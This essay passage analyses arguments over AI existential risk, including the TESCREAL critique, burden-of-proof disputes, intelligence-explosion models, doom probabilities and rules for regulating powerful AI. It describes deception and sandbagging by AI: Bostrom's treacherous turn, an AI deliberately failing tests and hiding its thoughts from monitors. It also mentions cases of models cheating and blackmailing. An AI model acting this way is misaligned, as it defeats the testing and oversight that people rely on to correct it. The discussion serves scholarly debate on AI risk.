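Hughes uses the comparison for a limited purpose. In the abstract of *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he writes that it can help people separate "grounded assessments of catastrophic risks" from the psychological baggage that comes with them. His 2026 argument that AI might end the human race is therefore consistent with the comparison.

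### TESCREAL and the technoprogressives

The same comparison can be made of technoprogressives. Hughes accepts that scholars have long traced the Enlightenment idea of progress to Christian hopes for a new world, and he places technoprogressivism in the Enlightenment tradition. A movement that expects people to end poverty and perhaps death by their own efforts looks a lot like postmillennialism. Hughes ended his 2012 article by hoping that the economic crisis would produce a new egalitarian movement that promised anti-aging treatment for all, a basic income and world government, and he was happy to call this movement millennialist.

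Others have made the comparison less kindly. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is Max More's libertarian branch of transhumanism, and cosmism envisions humanity spreading through space. The rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping ideologies have a common origin, and that their followers use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. Technoprogressives are mostly transhumanists, so this grouping includes both Hughes and the institute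 he called messianic.

Torres includes Yudkowsky even though Yudkowsky wants to stop AGI. When someone asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent it, Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, so that humanity would still have a chance of reaching the stars. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres took 40,000 survivors as a cautious estimate and concluded, from a world population of about 8.05 billion, that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die for a techno-utopian vision. Many people don't share Yudkowsky's hope of reaching the stars, but he was comparing those deaths with the extinction he expects from AGI, and a person with no interest in space could also prefer a few survivors to none.

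Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to the TESCREAL critique in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They argued that the critique works like a conspiracy theory, lumping together philosophies that contradict one another, and they defended a left-wing futurism. Hughes had already traced transhumanism back through British Marxist scientists such as J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1923 imagined people choosing their own genetic traits but rejected the authoritarian eugenics of the time. Hughes and Sennesh disputed the acronym again in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) and discussed what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might be.

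"Conspiracy theory" is too strong for part of what Gebru and Torres say. The links between these groups are real, and nobody hid them. Bostrom co-founded the transhumanist association and the IEET, and Thiel funded both life-extension research and Yudkowsky's institute. But people with a common history can want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt the most advanced AI, Andreessen compares slowing AI to murder, and Hughes wants to make AGI a public utility. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and it gives very little information about what these people want done about AI.

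*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly everything Gebru and Torres say about millenarianism echoes Christian and political debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. If religious origins were enough to discredit an idea, they would discredit Gebru and Torres's critique as well as the ideas it targets.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, offer a more useful criticism. They argue that a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates their field. Researchers who follow it count the loss of a vast technological future as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, which reflects values that most people don't hold. Cremer and Kemp also call the approach undemocratic, because it suits elites who are helping to create the risks. They would separate the study of extinction from any one group's idea of paradise.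 A technoprogressive could accept all of this and still worry that AI might kill everyone, since people who don't want to live forever or settle other planets also have reason to want to survive.

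## Who must prove what in the argument about doom

Whether AI will kill anyone is a question for evidence, and finding religious habits of thought in people who fear AI does not settle it. The two sides disagree about who has to supply that evidence, and they tend to mix up three claims that need different amounts of support.

| Claim | What a defender has to show | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
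| Doom is inevitable | Every way of building advanced AI ends in catastrophe | One believable way of building it safely |
| Doom is likely | The chance is high, given everything people know | Good evidence that the chance is low |
| Nobody can rule doom out | At least one route to catastrophe remains open | Proof that every route is closed |

Few people defend the first claim in full. Omohundro expected his drives to appear "without special precautions", and Muehlhauser wrote only that a benevolent machine "could easily go awry". Yudkowsky and Soares come closest, but they limit their claim to AI built with something like present methods. Critics sometimes think that refuting the first claim also refutes the second, and people who fear AI sometimes defend the third and then talk as if they had established the second.

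Loosemore used his incoherence argument to try to refute the third claim, at least for scenarios like the dopamine drip. That argument fails, but his separate complaint about the burden of proof could still be right.

### Loosemore's two demands

In his 2014 IEET paper, Loosemore compared AI research to the early days of flight, when a few inventors were tinkering with flapping wings. He was surprised that anyone would make categorical statements about how the finished machines would behave. By his count, there were no logic-based AIs at the human level, and he remarked that zero "is not a good number to quote" in support of claims about what is inevitable.

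The lack of a finished machine is a good objection to the claim that doom is inevitable, but it has less force against a warning about what could happen. Someone in 1890 could have warned that a flying machine would fall if its engine stopped, because the warning depended on gravity and not on experience with aircraft. Omohundro thought the economics of rational choice gave him a similarly general basis. Whether it does is open to dispute, but the lack of a machine doesn't settle the question.

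Loosemore made his second demand in the 2015 LessWrong discussion, where he said it was now up to his opponents to find a failure that an AI weighing a huge number of constraints wouldn't avoid. He believed such an AI would avoid every failure they had described. They couldn't answer that engineers might not use this fix, because, as he pointed out, the scenarios are supposed to show an AI going wrong even though its engineers did their best to make it friendly.

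One reply was that the scenarios are "merely illustrative". Engineers can probably guard against any failure that somebody has described, but there may be a great many that nobody has thought of. If there are 200 possible failures, and engineers have an independent 99 percent chance of preventing each one, they have only about a 13 percent chance of preventing all 200.

Loosemore denied that the failures were independent. He thought they all came from an AI's inability to take context into account, so one design change would remove them all. If he was right about the cause, the calculation doesn't apply. His opponents would then need a reason to expect failures with other causes, because anyone can say that any machine may have a fault nobody has imagined.

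Loosemore complained about missing constraints in the example of forced sterilization. The critic who had taken up the challenge with that example replied that the constraints against sterilization hadn't disappeared, but other constraints had outweighed them. Each thought the other owed an explanation, and neither had a working system to test.

Another participant asked whether people discussing why airplanes crash should assume that engineers have already made every obvious improvement, and said it would be better to look for general principles and draw up lists and tests. If critics can't name the part of a new aircraft that will break, that is evidence of safety only to the extent that they had a good chance of finding the fault. Nobody had much chance of finding faults in swarm relaxation, since it existed only as an outline.

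Loosemore also made categorical statements. He wrote in 2014 that swarm relaxation systems would be "inherently stable in a way that is barely understood today", and that logic-based designs would always be less intelligent than people. Both statements are about machines that nobody had built. He softened his conclusion in the version he posted on LessWrong, calling the doomsday scenarios "extremely implausible" in the abstract and saying that an AI that repaired its own design would "probably" be safer. Those claims need evidence about likelihood, just as his opponents' claims do.

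### Goertzel's search for the argument

In his 2010 essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which the IEET republished, Goertzel granted that AGI might wipe out humanity but asked why anyone thought it probably would. He had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, although he says the only research he directed was his own OpenCog project. He wrote the essay after readers of his blog told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety was much the same as killing everyone.

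By the Scary Idea, Goertzel meant the claim that developing advanced AGI without a design that is provably not dangerous is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for it, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
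2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
3. After reaching a certain level, an AGI is fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless the AI was provably friendly at the start.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but rejected the second, because human values have changed many times and seem robust to him. He didn't know how to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, but thought one very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff would turn out if the AI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was.

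It was fair to ask people who prided themselves on their reasoning to write their argument down. Several have since done so, including Bostrom in *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith in a 2021 report, so the complaint that no argument exists is out of date, though the complaint that the premises need more support still applies. But Goertzel answered the fourth premise by saying he didn't know, which is as good a reason to doubt that a takeoff would probably end well as to doubt that it would probably end badly. One LessWrong reader wondered whether Goertzel was almost certain that his own AI would set off a good intelligence explosion.

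Goertzel also doubted that anyone could meet the demand for a proof of safety, because physicists might revise the laws that a proof relied on and "safety" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow such a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and develop a theory of AI ethics by studying them.

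### The evidence for an intelligence explosion

The most detailed criticism of the third premise comes from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who is not a technoprogressive. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim so implausible at the outset that its defenders need very strong evidence, and he argues that they don't have it.

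Bostrom's version starts from a simple equation:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve further. Once the AI does most of the work itself, the effort should rise in proportion to its intelligence, I. The result then depends on how recalcitrance changes. In the table, k is a constant.

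| As the AI improves, further improvement becomes | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, in proportion to I | k × I² | Intelligence heads for infinity by a fixed date |
| Neither easier nor harder | k × I | Exponential growth, which may be slow |
| Harder, in proportion to I | k | The same gain every year |

Bostrom's intelligence explosion requires something like the first row. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. He supported the assumption with Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years. He took this to show that roughly constant effort had produced accelerating progress.

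Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. The research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Other fields have the same problem, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but for fewer than one by the 2000s. Rapid growth can also stop. In 1960, one group of researchers extended the trend in world population and found that the population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

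These are good reasons not to believe in an infinite or nearly infinite intelligence explosion, but weaker reasons to doubt a smaller one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

Recent studies use data on AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a collection of tasks. Progress can let AI do more of these tasks, or let it do more research with the same computing power on tasks it already performs. Progress can keep accelerating without more computers or people only if both happen fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that the first is probably fast enough and the second is borderline. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations.

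*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though the data are limited. The evidence is mixed on whether researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. The gains from automating AI research had not reached the level needed for an explosion, but newer systems were probably getting close.

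Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial, and he still argued against the hypothesis in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. That is hard to call uncontroversial when a model based on recent progress gives nearly even odds of an explosion. But the explosion in Tadepalli's model is a self-sustaining acceleration, which could stop long before machines were as far above people as people are above mice. The newer work supports fast progress much more than it supports the godlike machine of older accounts.

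A slower rise wouldn't make AI safe. Thorstad acknowledges that some newer arguments, including Carlsmith's, don't need an intelligence explosion. He thinks anyone who makes these arguments has to explain in more detail how an AI could defeat people who had time to respond, and why hacking, money and manipulation would be enough to wipe out humanity when all the world's nuclear weapons probably would not be.

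His demand for evidence applies to optimists too. He cites Loosemore and Goertzel, who expect an intelligence explosion and whose 2012 chapter set a minimum target of 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Anyone who promises that such a machine will cure diseases needs as much evidence that it can exist as someone who fears it will kill everyone.

### How many things have to go wrong

Fast improvement is only one step in most arguments for doom. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen. People build AGI, it becomes far more capable than they are, training gives it long-term goals that nobody intended, it turns against people to achieve them, nobody corrects the fault in time, and the AI wins. If each step has a 60 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is

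0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047

or about 5 percent. A person could therefore think every step more likely than not and still consider doom improbable. At 80 percent each, the total is about 26 percent. Eisikovits made a similar point about an AI's plans, which could fail at any stage, but here the steps belong to the argument itself.

The calculation is correct only if each figure takes the earlier steps into account, and people easily forget to do this. The steps may all depend on a single fact, such as how hard it is to control what an AI learns in training. Suppose each step has a 90 percent chance if control is hard and a 30 percent chance if it is easy, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each step considered alone still has a 60 percent chance. But the chance of all six is now

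0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.27

or 27 percent, more than five times as high. Every step that happens is a sign that control is hard, which makes the next step more likely. After the first, the chance of the second has already risen from 60 to 75 percent.

There may also be more than one route to catastrophe. Goertzel, for example, worried more about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction than about a hard takeoff, and such misuse doesn't require the AI to have unintended goals. Three independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a total chance of about 14 percent.

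The same method can make safety look improbable. Someone could list six things that have to go right, such as developers testing thoroughly and governments enforcing the rules, and give each of them 60 percent. Multiplying the figures would give safety about a 5 percent chance and doom 95 percent. Which list is better depends on whether its steps are necessary, so each side still has to argue for its list.

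In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund contest, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent. Bates argues that averages mislead when the chance of each step toward catastrophe is extremely uncertain, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

To see how this can happen, suppose each of the six steps has a true chance of either 30 or 90 percent, decided by a separate coin toss. The average chance of doom is again about 5 percent. But the true chance is 2 percent or less in roughly two-thirds of cases, because a few unlucky combinations pull the average up. Someone who can't tell which combination is real should still use the average as their own probability of doom. A low estimate like this depends heavily on the assumption that the uncertainties are separate, since the average would be 27 percent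 if one coin toss decided all six steps.

### Whether good behavior is evidence

Goertzel wanted to learn about AI by studying early systems. Bostrom thinks a hostile AI might pass any test until it was too strong for people to stop, and then turn against them, which he calls a "treacherous turn". The legal scholar John Danaher examined this idea in a 2015 paper. He doesn't argue from technoprogressive politics, although the IEET published his summary of it.

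Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares Bostrom's argument to one that sceptical theists make about God. Suppose a deer dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire. Some atheists argue that its suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about God's reasons to conclude that the suffering is pointless. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even when an AI seems safe in repeated tests, people can't conclude that it is safe, because a superintelligence could be following a long-term plan that they can't understand.

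This doubt makes it hard for the theist to decide how to act. A sceptical theist who finds an injured child tied to a tree in the woods would seem to have no basis for deciding whether to help, since the child's suffering might serve some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem for anyone who works with AI. Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately fail difficult tests to seem weaker than it is. If so, Danaher wrote, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already be biding its time.

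Danaher considers two conclusions. One is that the treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs and that Bostrom should abandon or revise it. He compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people sensibly ignore in everyday life. The other is that Bostrom is right and should be even more worried than he is. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but asks both sides to decide how remote a possibility can be before it stops mattering.

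The comparison with Hume is less damaging than it looks, because the sun doesn't know that anyone is watching and has nothing to gain by fooling them. People already give less weight to good behavior when they suspect a performance, as restaurant inspectors do when the owner knew they were coming, but they need a particular reason for that suspicion. Kaj Sotala, a researcher and writer on AI risk, objected that people could be confident that no existing AI had made a treacherous turn, because they knew a lot about how those systems worked. In his summary for the IEET, Danaher conceded that he had pushed the point too far, though he still doubted that anyone would recognize the moment when an AI first thought of deceiving people.

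A calculation shows what tests can do. Suppose a developer begins with three possibilities:

- a 90 percent chance that the AI is well motivated and passes every test
- an 8 percent chance that it is hostile but clumsy, and gives itself away in one test out of twenty
- a 2 percent chance that it is hostile and never slips

After 100 clean tests, the AI is very unlikely to be the clumsy kind, and the chance that it is hostile has fallen from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent. Another thousand tests would barely change this. Good behavior is therefore evidence, but only against an AI that would have misbehaved in the tests. To reduce the remaining 2.2 percent, the developer needs another kind of evidence, such as the knowledge of a system's inner workings that Sotala relied on. Bostrom warns that a clever enough AI might also disguise its thoughts from people monitoring them.

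The treacherous turn also supports Bostrom's argument less than his readers might think. It can be a reason not to lower the probability of doom when an AI behaves well, but it is not a reason to raise that probability. Someone who thought doom unlikely before the tests should still think it unlikely after learning that the tests were worthless.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, raise this kind of objection against Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that the two men make no testable predictions about existing systems and explain away the friendliness of current models. A coworker who brings cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, they write, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The three are not technoprogressives, and they have a stake in the matter because their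 critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

The cookie example relies on people's experience that coworkers often bring in cookies and very rarely poison anyone. Nobody has a comparable record of AIs that had the chance to take over. A commenter on the essay also replied that a logical argument can be a good reason for concern, because the dangerous behavior might not appear until an AI was very capable.

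That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it has to apply it consistently. A person's current probability of doom should equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely they think each observation is. If someone at 50 percent thinks a model is as likely to cheat on a test as not, and would go up to 60 percent if it cheated, they have to go down to 40 percent if it doesn't. Carlsmith's complaint about people who count only bad behavior as evidence therefore applies to Yudkowsky and Soares if they cite cases of blackmail and cheating but dismiss the friendliness of current models.

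### Numbers for the probability of doom

Many people summarize their view of AI doom as a single probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who aren't technoprogressives either, think these estimates are little better than guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they look for a method that could justify such estimates.

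Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI rest on personal judgment, because there are no records of similar extinctions and no theory of AI from which to calculate the risk. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Nobody has ever seen a huge asteroid strike the Earth, but astronomers can estimate that risk because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as the size rises. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

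A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to support their estimate of doom, because it is nearly impossible to catch someone who exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to err on the high side.

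They also suspect that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting in the first place. This may well be true, and it is a reason to distrust high estimates, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. If there is no sound method for estimating the risk, a figure of one in a million is as unjustified as 10 percent. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that have low confidence, but dismissing a forecast of doom doesn't show that doom is improbable.

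One reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an event with no precedent. In a footnote answering a related objection, they say they examined only the reasons why estimates might be too high. They explain that people were using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom, and that whoever wants such limits has to justify them. That may be a good rule for governments, but the size of a risk doesn't depend on whether the people warning about it want restrictions.

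## Who must prove what before powerful AI is built

Governments can't wait for everyone to agree on the probability of doom. Companies are already building more powerful AI, so a government that does nothing has in effect decided to let them continue. Governments need a rule about who has to supply evidence and what happens if that party can't. Technoprogressives took their rule from medicine, but people have proposed at least three others that could apply to AI.

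### Four rules

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Under the version adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments should not postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage because they lack full scientific certainty. People who want protection still have to show that serious damage is plausible and that the protection is cost-effective. Stronger versions require innovators to prove that a technology is safe before anyone uses it.

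Max More published his proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It requires people who want to restrict a technology to justify the restriction and to count the benefits it would prevent as fully as the harms. If they can't, development continues. This corrects a real bias, because regulators are blamed when they approve a harmful drug but rarely when people die waiting for a good one. But the rule works badly for sudden disasters, because the evidence that would justify a restriction might not appear until the disaster happens.

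Hughes's rule that makers must prove a human enhancement safe follows the way governments regulate medicines. A drug company can test a drug on volunteers, but can't sell it until it has shown a public agency that the drug is safe and works, a standard known as "safety and efficacy". A technoprogressive who treated AI the same way would let companies develop powerful models, but not release them until they had shown that the models were safe and worked as claimed.

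The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton signed, is stricter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that development would be safe.

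| Rule | Who must show what | Whom they must convince | What happens if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary principle (1992 version) | People who want protection: that serious harm is plausible and protection is worth its cost | Governments | Development continues |
| Precautionary principle (strong versions) | Developers: that the technology is safe | Governments | Nobody may use it |
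| Proactionary principle | People who want a restriction: that it is worth the benefits it prevents | Whoever would impose it | Development continues |
| Safety and efficacy | Developers: that the product is safe and works | A public agency | Developers may test it but not sell it |
| Ban until safety is shown | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence: that they can do it safely and that people want it | Scientists and the public | Nobody may build it |

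Drug trials work because each failure harms few people. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000 will have one. In general, n trials without a failure give the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To be equally confident that an AI had less than a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator would need about three million independent trials without a failure, and any of those trials could cause the catastrophe.

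David Wood similarly warns in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026) that a misaligned AI, like a dangerous germ, could escape from a supposedly secure laboratory during a test. He therefore wants clear evidence of safety at the design phase, before testing begins. This requirement is sensible, but it might amount to a ban on the kind of AI developers now build, because they can't yet read a trained network's goals from its design.

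A ban makes some of the evidence harder to get. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom argues that safety research will probably advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. He calls this a "safety windfall". The signatories could reply that researchers have already learned a lot from weaker models, and that the knowledge gained from some experiments would not justify the danger.

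A further problem with strong versions of the precautionary principle is that bans can also do serious harm. If an advanced AI would have cured fatal diseases, nobody can prove that going without it is safe. A government therefore has to compare the two dangers, which requires at least rough numbers.

### When to demand proof

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make developers prove that an advanced AI is safe, and expects this to delay the AI by a year. Let p be the chance that the AI would kill everyone if nobody demanded proof, r the share of that risk that the demand would remove, L the number of lives at stake, and C the number of lives lost because of the delay. On average, the demand saves more lives than it costs if

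p × r × L > C

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and roughly 40 million of those deaths are related to aging. If the AI has a 50 percent chance of ending these deaths, a year's delay costs 0.5 × 40 million, or 20 million lives on average. With 8 billion lives at stake and a demand that removes a tenth of the risk, the government should demand proof if

p > 20 million / (0.1 × 8 billion) = 0.025

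or 2.5 percent. The figures are only illustrative, and the table shows how much depends on them.

| Change to the example | Demand proof if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| The demand removes half of the risk | 0.5% |
| The demand removes only 1 percent of the risk | 25% |
| The delay lasts five years and still removes a tenth of the risk | 12.5% |
| Other research already has a 40 percent chance of ending deaths from aging | 0.5% |
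| A trillion future people count as well | 0.02% |

The share of the risk that a demand for proof would remove, r, matters as much as the probability of disaster, p, though people argue mostly about p. In the original example, the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament (at 3 percent) should demand proof and the median forecaster (at 0.38 percent) shouldn't. If the demand removed all of the risk, the threshold would be 0.25 percent and both should demand proof. A demand that produced only paperwork would have an r close to zero, and even someone very afraid of AI would have little reason to support it.

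Binder reached a result similar to the 2.5 percent threshold with a different model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). He was surprised at how easily a few percent risk of killing everyone could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even greater risks. His worrying conclusion was that spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely, since people might launch a safer AI sooner.

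C is unusually high for technoprogressives. Someone who thinks that dying of old age is natural and acceptable can set C near zero, and will then want proof however small p is. The signatories of the 2014 Declaration wanted more research into aging, and one of Wood's design commitments is to protect anyone who wants to keep living from involuntary death, as far as reasonably achievable, and to reduce the burden of aging. People with these values see the 40 million who die each year as victims whom technology might have saved.

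But technoprogressives can lower C without changing their values if they find another way to treat aging. If other research already had a 40 percent chance of success, the AI would add only 10 percentage points. A year's delay would then lead to 4 million deaths instead of 20 million, and the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent.

The formula also slightly understates the harm of delay to people who hope to live much longer. It counts each death from aging as half a life, because the AI might not find a cure, but each death caused by AI as a whole life. Suppose a cure would give people another 1,400 years. Someone who dies of aging during the delay loses a 50 percent chance of those years, or 700 years on average. Someone killed by the AI loses the same chance, plus a 50 percent chance of an ordinary remaining life of about 40 years, for an average loss of 720 years. Measured in years, the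 two losses are nearly equal, and the threshold rises to almost 5 percent.

Counting future people has the opposite effect. A year's delay would do them little harm, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if these people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

Even so, the threshold stays above zero, because waiting is also dangerous. A well-behaved AI might have helped prevent a war or an engineered plague. If a year without it adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, the demand for proof must remove more than that to lower the overall risk. With r at 10 percent, p must then be above 1 percent, no matter how many future people are counted.

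### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Despite his earlier warnings about superintelligence, Bostrom argued in 2026 that waiting too long to build it could also be a terrible mistake. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas opponents of AGI often compare it to Russian roulette. He considers only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work, which he says in a note to the online version "might never get done".

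His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

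(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. With a gain of only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

Few people would accept a 97 percent chance of death for themselves, let alone for everybody. Bostrom notes that many people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later models allow for this caution. But he also says in a note that the risk in the model could stand for the fraction of people who would die. The same arithmetic then favors a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Most people would consider this monstrous, because the survivors' extra centuries don't compensate the dead.

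Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A society that gave extra weight to their interests would therefore move faster. This argument should interest technoprogressives, who care about the worst off, but it depends on whether poor people would get the life-extending treatment. Suppose a poor person had only a 1 percent chance of getting it and would otherwise live another 40 years. Their life expectancy with superintelligence would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or about 54 years, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97 percent to about 25 percent. Anyone who wants poor people to accept a risk from AI therefore has to show that poor people will share in the benefits.

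In reality, developers can wait while AI becomes safer. Let m₀ be the rate at which people die before the launch, m₁ the rate afterward, and s the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's model implies that developers should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

He sets m₀ at 1/40 a year and m₁ at 1/1,400. With these figures, the model gives the following results.

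| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

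But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If one person in 40 died each year, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die annually, more than three times the real number. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time to keep the model simple, but most people alive today are in little danger of dying next year. At today's death rate, the 19 percent in the second row would be about 6 percent, which is much closer to the thresholds in the earlier example but still a large risk to take with everyone's life.

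In Bostrom's more detailed models, which include the safety windfall, the best strategy is often to reach AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long worried about AI risk, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He writes that he is 58 and might not live to 65 because of AI, so he is judging the gamble as one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom set out to consider.

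### What technoprogressives propose

Technoprogressives have written more about who should own AI than about how dangerous it must be before governments stop it. In IEET's 2025 *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, Hughes calls the European Union's AI rules a good start. He also wants experiments with public ownership of the most powerful models or running them as public utilities. He argues that billions of people deserve a say in how language models work and a share of the profits because they wrote the training material. He thinks AI risk, like nuclear and biological weapons, shows the need for stronger transnational institutions.

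Of these ideas, the European rules are closest to the medicines model because they require makers of high-risk AI systems to check the systems before selling them. But the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Hughes's agenda is more about promoting technology than restraining it. He borrows from "abundance Democrats" such as the journalist Ezra Klein, who argue that progressives have regulated too much and built too little. He wants looser rules for clinical trials, especially for treatments that extend life. He even lists AGI, along with reversing aging and exploring space, among the "moonshot opportunities" that governments could use to speed up innovation.

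Public ownership would also change who has to convince whom. A private company can submit its evidence to a government agency, but if the government builds the AI, it may end up judging its own work. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress divided it in the 1970s. A public AI utility would need a regulator that didn't answer to the people running it.

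In the spring of 2026, Hughes gave a talk that added universal basic compute to the list, according to the IEET's May Day newsletter. Universal basic compute would give everyone a share of computing power, so that people who couldn't afford to buy it could also benefit from AI. This is a good technoprogressive answer to inequality, but it could make safety rules harder to enforce if people could use their shares to train whatever they liked. The risk would be smaller if the shares could run only models that a regulator had approved.

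Wood has written most directly about what governments should allow. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), he sets out four choices:

1. Let many organizations work toward superintelligence, but urge them to be careful.
2. Allow only one organization in the world to build it.
3. Stop everyone from taking specific steps toward it until it is clear how to make it safe.
4. Stop all major improvements in AI until it is clear that they won't lead to it by accident.

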